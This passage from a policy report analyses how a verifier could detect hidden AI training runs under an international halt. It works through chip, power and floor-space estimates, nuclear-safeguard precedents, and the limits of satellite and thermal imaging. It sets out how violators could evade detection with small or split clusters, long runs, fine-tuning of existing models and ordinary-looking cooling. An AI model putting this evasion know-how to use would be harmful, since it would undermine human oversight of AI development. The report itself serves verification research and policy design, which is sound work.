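| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Both ideas carry over to computing. A significant quantity would be the smallest amount of undeclared computing that could produce a model the halt forbids, and the timeliness goal would be shorter than the time needed to train that model. But the two depend on each other, because a job that takes 90 days on 1,000 H100e takes only nine on 10,000. A verifier worried about larger clusters therefore has to look more often, although larger clusters are easier to see.

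The nuclear amounts are also stable. The IAEA gives the same significant quantities in its 2022 glossary as in 2001, although critics think they were always too high by a factor of two to eight. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the equivalent figure for AI would have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years. The parties to a halt would need a way to lower it without renegotiating the whole agreement each time.

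When the agency plans measurements to account for declared material, it also sets a target chance of detection, which is 90% where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. Baker notes that the chance of finding a violation is hard to quantify where espionage and other informal methods play a large part, as they usually do with undeclared sites. The 90% confidence that Baker and colleagues suggest for AI therefore has a precedent at declared sites, but not in the search for hidden ones.

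### Three inspections or seven

Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, because measurements alone can't settle it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared the visits would allow, rather than a finding by seismologists.

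A simple model shows why the science couldn't settle the choice between three and seven visits a year. Suppose there are 70 ambiguous tremors a year, an illustrative figure, and inspectors visit some of them at random. If one tremor were a secret test, they would have a 4% chance of reaching it with three visits and a 10% chance with seven. If the cheating state needed five tests that year, the chances of reaching at least one would be about 20% and 42%. Seven visits are clearly better than three, but the calculation doesn't establish that seven are enough. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors first.

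The talks did not produce a complete ban. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The negotiators also disagreed on other issues, so the gap between three and seven inspections does not fully explain the outcome.

Daley also describes how opponents of a test ban used a real technical problem to argue against it. A large enough underground cavity muffles the seismic signal of an explosion, but how well this would work in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Daley expects the same argument about hidden training runs. He recommends that the parties test detection methods together before their positions harden, and publish the uncertainty in the results. As a precedent,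 an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system for the 1996 test ban treaty.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and a few particles on a wall can reveal past nuclear work. AI chips leave no equivalent residue, so once they are gone, inspectors would have to rely on power equipment, records and people's memories, all of which are easier to explain innocently than a particle of enriched uranium.

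The second difference is how common the technology is. States generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so an undeclared one is strong evidence of a violation. AI chips are commercial products with many lawful owners, some of whom will fail to register them out of carelessness or to avoid paperwork. An undeclared cluster would justify questions, but it would be weaker evidence of a secret training project, and a verifier would spend much of its time on false leads. Chip accounting, which compares chips made with chips declared, is the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's material balance, but it has to cover years of sales made before anyone was counting.

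Material taken from a nuclear plant usually needs further processing at a second facility, so inspectors have more time and another site to look for. The IAEA can therefore inspect some declared sites less often once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared ones. Chips work as soon as someone installs and powers them, so confidence that a state has no hidden data centers would not justify inspecting its declared ones less often.

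The largest difference is probably time, because a training run may last only a few months. If an inspector visits a hidden site once a year on a random day, the chance of arriving during a 90-day run is about 25%, and during a nine-day run about 2.5%. The visit might still reveal the chips before or after the run, but after the run the model could already have been copied elsewhere. Daley argues that the other side would then learn of the run too late for the detection to serve as a warning.

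Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI agreements despite these differences. His argument mainly concerns rules enforced through mechanisms built into chips and inspections of those mechanisms, so it is stronger for chips a verifier already knows about. He also notes that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly. The IAEA took six years to get from the discovery in Iraq to the Model Additional Protocol, and each state then had to accept it separately. An AI verifier that waited to discover a hidden project before seeking the right to search would give such a project time for many training runs.

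## What a hidden training run needs in chips, power and space

A verifier searching for a hidden project has to know what kind of building to look for, and works this out by converting the training run's total FLOP into chips, megawatts and floor space. The arithmetic is easy, but some inputs are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### From operations to buildings

The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilization and the running time in seconds. Utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is well below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At an assumed 40% utilization, one H100e running for 180 days performs

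9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 15,552,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing a training total by this number gives the cluster that would finish the run in 180 days.

| Training total (FLOP) | H100e for 180 days | IT power at 1 kW per H100e | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.16 MW | 30–70 m² |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | 300–700 m² |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 16 MW | 3,000–7,000 m² |
| 5 × 10^26 | 81,000 | 81 MW | 16,000–35,000 m² |
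| 10^27 | 162,000 | 162 MW | 32,000–70,000 m² |

The lower floor areas are based on an estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, that a facility with 10,000 H100e drawing about 10 MW would need roughly 2,000 m². The higher ones are based on a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* lists three buildings there from county filings, including one for chillers and pumps. Together they have about 102,000 m² of floor for 238 MW of data halls, or 430 m² per megawatt. The largest building has two stories, so it takes up less ground than its floor area suggests. A 12-meter container can hold 100 H100e, so the smallest run in the table would fit in two containers.

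Two of the table's assumptions could be wrong, with opposite effects on the chip counts. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At the same utilization, this halves every chip count. But 40% utilization may be too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but weaker memory and connections between chips. At 20%, every chip count doubles. A verifier should therefore treat each chip count as a range from about half to twice the stated number, even before allowing for different run lengths.

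### Longer runs on smaller clusters

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100e for 90 days, 16,000 for 180 days or 8,000 for a year. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense for commercial developers.

The reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer who starts today is mostly committed to today's methods for the whole run, while one who waits a few months can start with better ones and may finish with a better model on the same date. In a simple version of this model, the best length for a run is

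length in years = 1 / (ln a + ln h)

where a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year and h the factor by which computing per dollar improves. With Epoch's central values of 3 and 1.35, this gives 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch's median estimate.

A halt would change both inputs. A hidden project that cannot get new chips has no reason to wait for better ones, so h becomes 1 and the best run length rises to 11 months. If restrictions on research also slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the best length would be about two and a half years. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need only about 3,200 H100e. The nine-month limit therefore describes commercial practice well enough but is a poor guide to how long a violator's run might last.

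A longer run also gives the verifier more chances to detect it. Yearly inspections at random times would have about a 50% chance of catching a 180-day run in progress, but would catch a run lasting two and a half years at least twice. The staff would also have to keep the secret for longer, and the finished model would be based on old methods. A patient violator can still choose a smaller cluster, so the verifier has to search for clusters well below the sizes in the table, but has more time to find them.

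### Less power for the same computing

The table uses 1 kW of IT power per H100e, which is too low for older equipment and too high for the newest. The efficiency figure in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that an H100 draws about 700 W on its own. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server multiplies a chip's power by 1.53, and network switches and other computing equipment multiply it by a further 1.14, which brings an H100 to about 1.2 kW of IT power. Cooling and electrical losses add 40% at peak, so the building needs about 1.7 kW per chip. Those multipliers come from newer Nvidia systems and are only approximate for an H100.

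Newer chips do more work per watt. The table below divides the IT power of several sites by their computing capacity. The current and planned figures come from Epoch AI's overview of the largest sites, its pages on Microsoft's Wisconsin campus and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and its *Google Omaha*.

| Site | H100e | IT power | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, April 2024 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 2.0 |
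| Google Omaha, 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2, planned for 2027 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | 0.84 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | 4,528,000 | 2,263 MW | 0.50 |
| Google Omaha, planned for 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 0.44 |

Site-wide averages understate the fall in power per H100e because they include old buildings. At Omaha, Epoch assigns 79 MW to each building. The first, from 2024, has 40,000 H100e, or 2 kW per H100e. The third, from June 2026, added 111,000, or 0.7 kW each. The fifth, planned for July 2028, would add 401,000, or 0.2 kW each. A cluster of 16,000 H100e would need 32 MW with the first building's equipment and about 3 MW with the fifth's.

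These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. At most sites Epoch doesn't know the number of chips, so it estimates the power and divides by the consumption of whichever chip it thinks the owner installed. The ratio therefore mostly reflects the manufacturer's specifications for that chip. Epoch's 8-bit measure also favors chips that are especially good at 8-bit operations. But the general trend has independent support, since the efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, which halves the power needed for a fixed amount of computing roughly every two years.

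How much a violator could exploit this depends on which chips it has. A cluster of H100s hidden in 2024 will still need about 1.2 kW per chip in 2028. If the verifier tracks every new chip after a halt begins, hidden clusters are left with older ones, and the power they need for a given capacity stops falling. If newer chips leak out, each generation lets a hidden site of the same capacity use less power and give off less heat, which makes it harder to detect. Tracking new chips therefore helps keep power and heat useful for finding clusters of older ones.

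### Where proposals draw the line

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a limit in FLOP. The lowest is 10^24, in the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both propose 10^27.

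| Proposal | Training banned above | Monitoring or license above | Ban on processing speed above | H100e that reach the training ban in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 160 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | 1,600 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 162,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 162,000 |

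The highest and lowest compute thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand, and the clusters a verifier would have to find differ in size by the same factor. A hidden site that could perform 10^27 FLOP in six months would be one of the larger data centers in the world, while one that could perform 10^24 FLOP in that time would fit in a large room.

The speed limits make the higher bans stricter than they appear. *A Narrow Path*'s limit of 10^19 FLOP per second is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100e. At 40% utilization, a cluster that size would take almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations. A cluster at Aguirre's limit, about 100,000 H100e, would take less than ten months. A verifier enforcing *A Narrow Path* would therefore be looking for illegal clusters of 10,000 H100e long before any of them could complete a banned run.

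The MIRI draft sets its own cluster limit of 16 H100e. The claim that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP holds with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which Scher and colleagues also use in their cost estimates. With the less favorable assumptions in the table, the cluster would need about five years.

Scher and colleagues set their limit below the training compute of several existing models. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download. The largest training runs use far more. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the true number could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

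The largest publicly estimated run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have far more chips now, so larger runs have probably happened since, but companies rarely disclose these numbers. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Colossus 2 alone could perform almost 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 180 days under the table's assumptions, though nobody outside the companies knows whether any single run has used that much. A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP would therefore allow runs larger than Grok 4's, but it might prohibit runs as large as the largest already completed.

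The rapid growth of data centers also makes a cluster of a given size less conspicuous. In August 2024, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's records had 80,000 H100e, about as many as a training run the size of Grok 4's would need to finish in 180 days. By the summer of 2026, the largest had 1.1 million, so a cluster of 80,000 is now about 7% of the size of the largest.

### How fast better algorithms lower the requirement

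A violator needs only enough computing to reach whatever capability the halt is meant to prevent, which can be less than the largest run used. Researchers disagree widely about how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

The usual estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold a year, with a 90% interval of two to six in Epoch's version. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by estimated capability and compares how much computing earlier and later models needed to reach the same level. The reductions range from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about tenfold a year. But there were few models to compare, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

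The table below applies three of these rates to a capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach today. It shows how many H100e a later 180-day run would need to reach the same capability.

| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 times | 8,100 | 810 | 81 |
| 60 times | 1,350 | 23 | Less than 1 |

The last row is hard to believe over three years, since it implies that a single chip could repeat the work of a frontier cluster. The difference between the first two rows is the practical problem, because a verifier that prepares for threefold progress a year and encounters tenfold will, after two years, be looking for clusters 11 times too large.

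Small clusters may benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations and found that most gave small gains, less than tenfold in total, that didn't depend on the size of the run. The paper attributes much of the remaining progress to changes that help more as runs get larger, which makes the measured rate depend heavily on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. If this is right, someone training on 1,000 H100e can't divide last year's requirement by the rate measured at the frontier. The evidence concerns pre-training, the initial phase in which a language model learns to predict text, and doesn't show how much later improvements in reinforcement learning (RL) help small projects.

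All this makes a fixed FLOP limit unreliable after a few years. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, someone could match DeepSeek-R1 while staying under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months. If it cuts the compute tenfold a year, they could do so after about seven months. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable before any agreement takes effect, so their draft allows the parties to change the limit. Lowering it helps only as long as the verifier can find the smaller clusters that the new limit covers.

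The alternative is to slow the research itself. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Without them, he expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually, for instance if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He adds that letting a model work longer on each problem can raise its capabilities without further training. That could make a smaller training run dangerous, although using a model this way at scale may require a big cluster.

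### Starting from an existing model

Training from scratch is the most expensive way to get a capable model. A violator could instead steal a model or download a public one, then train it further. Barnett reports that the parameters of the leading open models total around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

The MIRI draft addresses this with a separate ban on further training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its main limit. Under the table's assumptions, 16 H100e would reach that threshold in about six months. Sixteen is also the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored sites, so a cluster within the size limit could still break the limit on further training. *A Narrow Path* avoids choosing a number by requiring a license for modifications that make a model more capable, but a verifier would then have to judge what the modification did as well as how much computing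 it used.

The danger added by 10^23 FLOP of further training depends on the starting model, so a verifier can't determine it from a chip count alone. The better the models in circulation when a halt begins, the less training a hidden cluster has to do to produce a dangerous one. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, without having that model's parameters. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose.

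A developer needs the cluster only until training ends. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A verifier that misses the training run will then have to look for something far smaller than anything in the first table.

### Experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning

The table counts only a single successful run. Developers first test ideas at small scale, generate training data, restart jobs that fail and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much three companies spent on final training runs as a share of all their spending on computing for research and development:

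| Company | R&D computing over about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

By these shares, a whole program costs between 4 and 10 times as much as its final runs. Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending rather than operations, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Spending is arguably the better measure when searching for hidden clusters, because chips that sit idle between experiments still have to be kept somewhere. If the final run takes 10^25 FLOP, the ratios imply that the whole program would keep a cluster of 1,600 H100e busy for two to five years. Finishing it within one year would take 3,500 to 8,300 H100e.

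The budgets of the two Chinese companies allow a rough check on this. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, $141 million to $216 million would rent roughly 5,000 to 16,000 H800s around the clock for a year. Both companies were behind the frontier and trained several models in that time, so a project with one goal might need fewer chips. Z.ai also owns some equipment that the figure leaves out.

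RL raises the requirement further because generating attempts at tasks uses little of the chips' capacity. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If half the operations in a run are RL at 10% utilization and the other half run at 40%, the run takes 2.5 times as much chip time as the table allows. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then need about 4,000 H100e for 180 days. These chips could be split among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run.

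A violator can skip some experiments by copying what others have already learned. But copying has limits, and a large final run cannot replace a good method. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Denain and Wu looked for evidence that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments, and they consider what they found inconclusive. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not, and without its Hailuo video models MiniMax's share falls to about 12% as well. A secret project staffed by people from a leading developer would be better placed than either company, because they would already know which experiments had worked.

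## Finding data centers from above by image and heat

Satellites can photograph almost any place on Earth without the local government's consent, so images are a natural starting point for a verifier who expects a state to hide a data center. Analysts can measure a large data center from orbit fairly well once they know where it is. Most published successes are of this kind, and there is much less evidence that analysts can find a data center without being told its location.

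### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the building has to get rid of it. Epoch AI builds its method for measuring data centers on this fact. Modern AI halls produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside, onto the roof or along the walls, where a satellite can photograph it. An analyst gets from the picture to the computing capacity in five steps:

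1. Check that the building is a data center. Three features together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.
2. Identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower, which evaporates water, has a few fans that are meters across, while an air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans. Seeing the small fans takes an image with pixels of 30 cm or less.
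3. Count the units and fans, measure them, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The formulas for this come from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by a factor that allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power.
5. Divide the IT power by what one chip draws, including its share of the server and network equipment. This gives the number of chips, which the analyst multiplies by the speed of each.

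Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, at one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. From these, it used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

That is a good check of the cooling capacity, but not of the IT power, which Epoch AI estimates at about 79 MW for each building there. The towers could remove more than twice the heat that one building's computers seem to produce, perhaps because they have spare capacity or also cool a neighboring building. Fans indicate how much heat a plant could remove, but the actual load may be much smaller.

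The product specifications imply that the real cooling capacity could be from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the units, but Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost perfect. In other cases, they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch used the reference data to tune it. A separate analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so when the estimate is 100 MW, the true figure is usually between 71 and 140 MW.

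Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch first applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Other buildings have almost no visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

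The last step, from power to chips, adds its own error, because Epoch usually has to infer the chip type from what the owner had bought by the time the building opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power for a site in Inner Mongolia, while Epoch AI's *Microsoft SAT40* estimates 65,000 H100e and 75 MW for one in Texas. By these estimates, the Chinese site draws more than twice the power but has only a quarter more computing capacity. At a hidden site, the verifier might not know the owner or the age of the chips. A reading of 10 MW could then mean 4,800 H100e at Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, or 12,000 at Abilene's.

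An image can sometimes also show whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists one Horinger building as operational in August 2026, partly because some of its cooling-tower fans show colored fringes. Satellites typically record an image's colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade leaves these fringes. They indicate that the cooling plant is removing heat, but not what the computers are doing.

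### Construction and compliance at known sites

Images show the most about a data center while it is being built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the usual order of work as clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, and then cooling and power equipment. Before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans.

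The study, by a trained imagery analyst, compares this sequence with announcements by Khazna, a data center builder, about its 100 MW facility in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A free European satellite image with 10-meter pixels, taken the day before the announcement, supported this by showing disturbed soil inside a new perimeter. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later said it would complete the first phase in December 2026.

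A verifier could use the same method to check a promise to stop building. But someone searching without a tip might have missed the Ajman site in its earliest image. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the site consisted of two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units near a power station. Little in the image would have distinguished it from any other building project.

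The second case study covers xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where the analyst identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of one large substation, about 150 MW, and another looked roughly the same size, which suggested a similar capacity. The utility later announced that it would supply another 150 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW, so the substations gave a better estimate in this case.

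Photographs from a plane also exposed a possible permit violation at Colossus. They showed 35 gas turbines in spring 2025, although xAI had permission for only 15. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and an October satellite image showed 12. Planes and drones can capture centimeter-scale detail and photograph a building from the side, but a state can close its airspace to them, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

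Both case studies began with a known address. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones can look generic.

### Searching without an address

Epoch AI usually begins with company announcements, news reports and databases, and turns to images once it has at least a rough location. It came closest to a real search in Madison County, Mississippi. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon was building there, its researchers scanned the county for freshly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. A verifier looking for a secret site might not know which county to search, and couldn't assume that the owner used a familiar design.

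As of November 6, 2026, Epoch estimates that its list covers 45% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30–78%. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of the world total by Epoch's estimate.

That 15% was the share held by the listed sites, not the share that was hidden. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the figure correctly, but its headline makes the two easy to confuse. Most of the other 85% was outside the scope of the project, which had begun with the largest American sites. Even the current 45% doesn't measure how well satellites find hidden data centers, because the list depends heavily on what owners and journalists have made public.

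Measuring that requires a test in which the searcher doesn't know which buildings are data centers. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, comes closer to such a test. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in the available sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

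Koopmanschap and Barten give neither the number of large sites tested nor the number of false alarms, and both matter a great deal. If a program finds all n sites in a random sample, the lowest true detection rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/n)

With 10 sites, this is 74%, and with 50 it is 94%. The result for small sites is just as uncertain, since a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit of about 10,000 H100e rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think a determined owner might hide a larger one.

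Cost is a lesser obstacle. Data centers become recognizable at about 50 cm per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists gives commercial image prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Photographing all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost at least $144 million, and probably several times that at the necessary resolution. A government could afford it, especially one with its own satellites, and could save money by starting with industrial areas. It would then have to work out which buildings in the pictures deserve a closer look.

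### Why smaller sites look ordinary

The classifier's results fit what engineers install at different sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten compared typical cooling equipment at three scales with a survey of American commercial buildings:

| Cluster | Power | Typical cooling | How common similar equipment is in US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
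| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of all kinds: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor area |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor area |

A 10 MW data center stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and an ordinary building that needs that much cooling is usually very large. A data center with the same heat load might occupy only 2,000 to 4,300 m², less than a quarter of the size at which cooling towers become common in ordinary buildings.

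At 1 MW, the mismatch mostly disappears. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices also use air-cooled chillers, so a few on a modest building are weak evidence of a data center. At 0.1 MW, the cluster needs only outdoor units like those of any shop or office. If the American percentages held elsewhere, every million commercial buildings would include about 30,000 with central chillers and 430,000 with packaged air conditioners. Sharper pictures would help an analyst identify these units, but ordinary buildings use the same ones.

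The table assumes 1 kW per H100e. At the ratio Epoch projects for Fairwater in 2028, the same 10 MW plant would support 20,000 H100e.

### A thousand visits for one site

Even a fairly accurate classifier can be impractical when almost all the buildings it examines are ordinary. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier has 100,000 candidate buildings, one of which contains a hidden cluster, and a program that wrongly flags 1% of the others. The program would flag about 1,000 ordinary buildings and, if it worked, the real site. Each flagged building would have about a 0.1% chance of being the right one. A team inspecting one building every working day would need around four years to visit them all, which is longer than most training runs.

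The verifier could make the program stricter to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, which would leave about 100 visits. But a stricter program is also more likely to reject the real site, particularly if that site looks unusual.

Adding a second kind of evidence, such as electricity records, is a better option. If the second check also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, only about 10 false alarms remain. If each check detects the real site 90% of the time, both would detect it 81% of the time, which is a small loss for avoiding 99% of the visits. But the mistakes probably won't be independent. A large hospital, for example, has big chillers and uses a lot of electricity around the clock, so both checks could flag it. The number of visits would therefore be between 10 and 1,000, and the verifier could narrow that range by trying both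 checks on a region where it already knows every building.

### Looking for heat

A 10 MW facility covering 2,000 m² gives off 5 kW of heat per square meter, about five times the power of direct midday sunlight, so heat might seem a more direct clue than cooling equipment. The roof would reach around 270 °C if it had to radiate all of this heat.

Fans and cooling towers carry most of a data center's heat away in moving air or water vapor, so the roof doesn't get very hot. Satellite temperature readings measure the radiation from surfaces, as *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) explains for cities. If, for illustration, 1% of the heat escaped through the roof, that would be 50 watts per square meter, enough to warm the roof by about 3 °C in a light wind. Differences in color and material can easily have a larger effect on a sunny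 day. The cooling units get warmer than the roof but are smaller.

A satellite's resolution determines whether it can detect the difference. Landsat, the American government's public imaging program, records surface temperatures at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026). SatVu, a British company, advertises 3.5-meter pixels. In the table, the smaller sites are assumed to be as compact as the 10 MW one, except for the smallest, which is a 12-meter container.

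| Cluster | Roof area | Rise in one Landsat pixel if the roof is 3 °C warmer | Number of 3.5-meter pixels on the roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 2,000 m² | 0.6 °C | About 160 |
| 1,000 H100e | 200 m² | 0.06 °C | About 16 |
| 100 H100e | 30 m² | 0.01 °C | 2 or 3 |

Landsat therefore has little chance of distinguishing even the largest of these from its surroundings. At the first two sizes, the finer images could show that a particular roof or chiller is warm, but many ordinary buildings also have warm roofs and chillers.

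Satellite operators' claims about such images should be read with some care. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises monitoring "24/7, regardless of weather", but one or two satellites in low orbit cannot watch a place continuously. The post appeared in January, eleven weeks before SatVu launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, and it doesn't say how often a satellite returns to the same site.

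Thermal satellites cannot see through cloud. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains that clouds absorb infrared radiation from the ground and emit their own, so the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top. Thin cloud makes the ground seem cooler than it is. A satellite that returns every 16 days would pass over a site five or six times during a 90-day training run, and cloud would make some of those passes unusable.

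SatVu's images also cover only 16 square kilometers each. Surveying all of China once would take about 600,000 of them, so they are best suited to places that somebody already has a reason to look at. SatVu markets them to investors who want to know whether a data center has started operating on schedule. Its example is an image of a Bitcoin mine in Texas that shows which transformers and cooling units are active. Bitcoin mining and AI training both turn electricity into heat, so this mine would be a false alarm in a search for hidden AI clusters.

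Thermal images could be more useful at declared sites that are supposed to be switched off. A halted data center should soon cool to the surrounding temperature, and a rival state could check this from orbit without relying on the inspectors' meters. Chillers still running at such a site would justify an immediate visit. A cold image would be weaker evidence of compliance, since a small part of a large campus could be running without noticeably warming it.

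### Underground, shared and underwater sites

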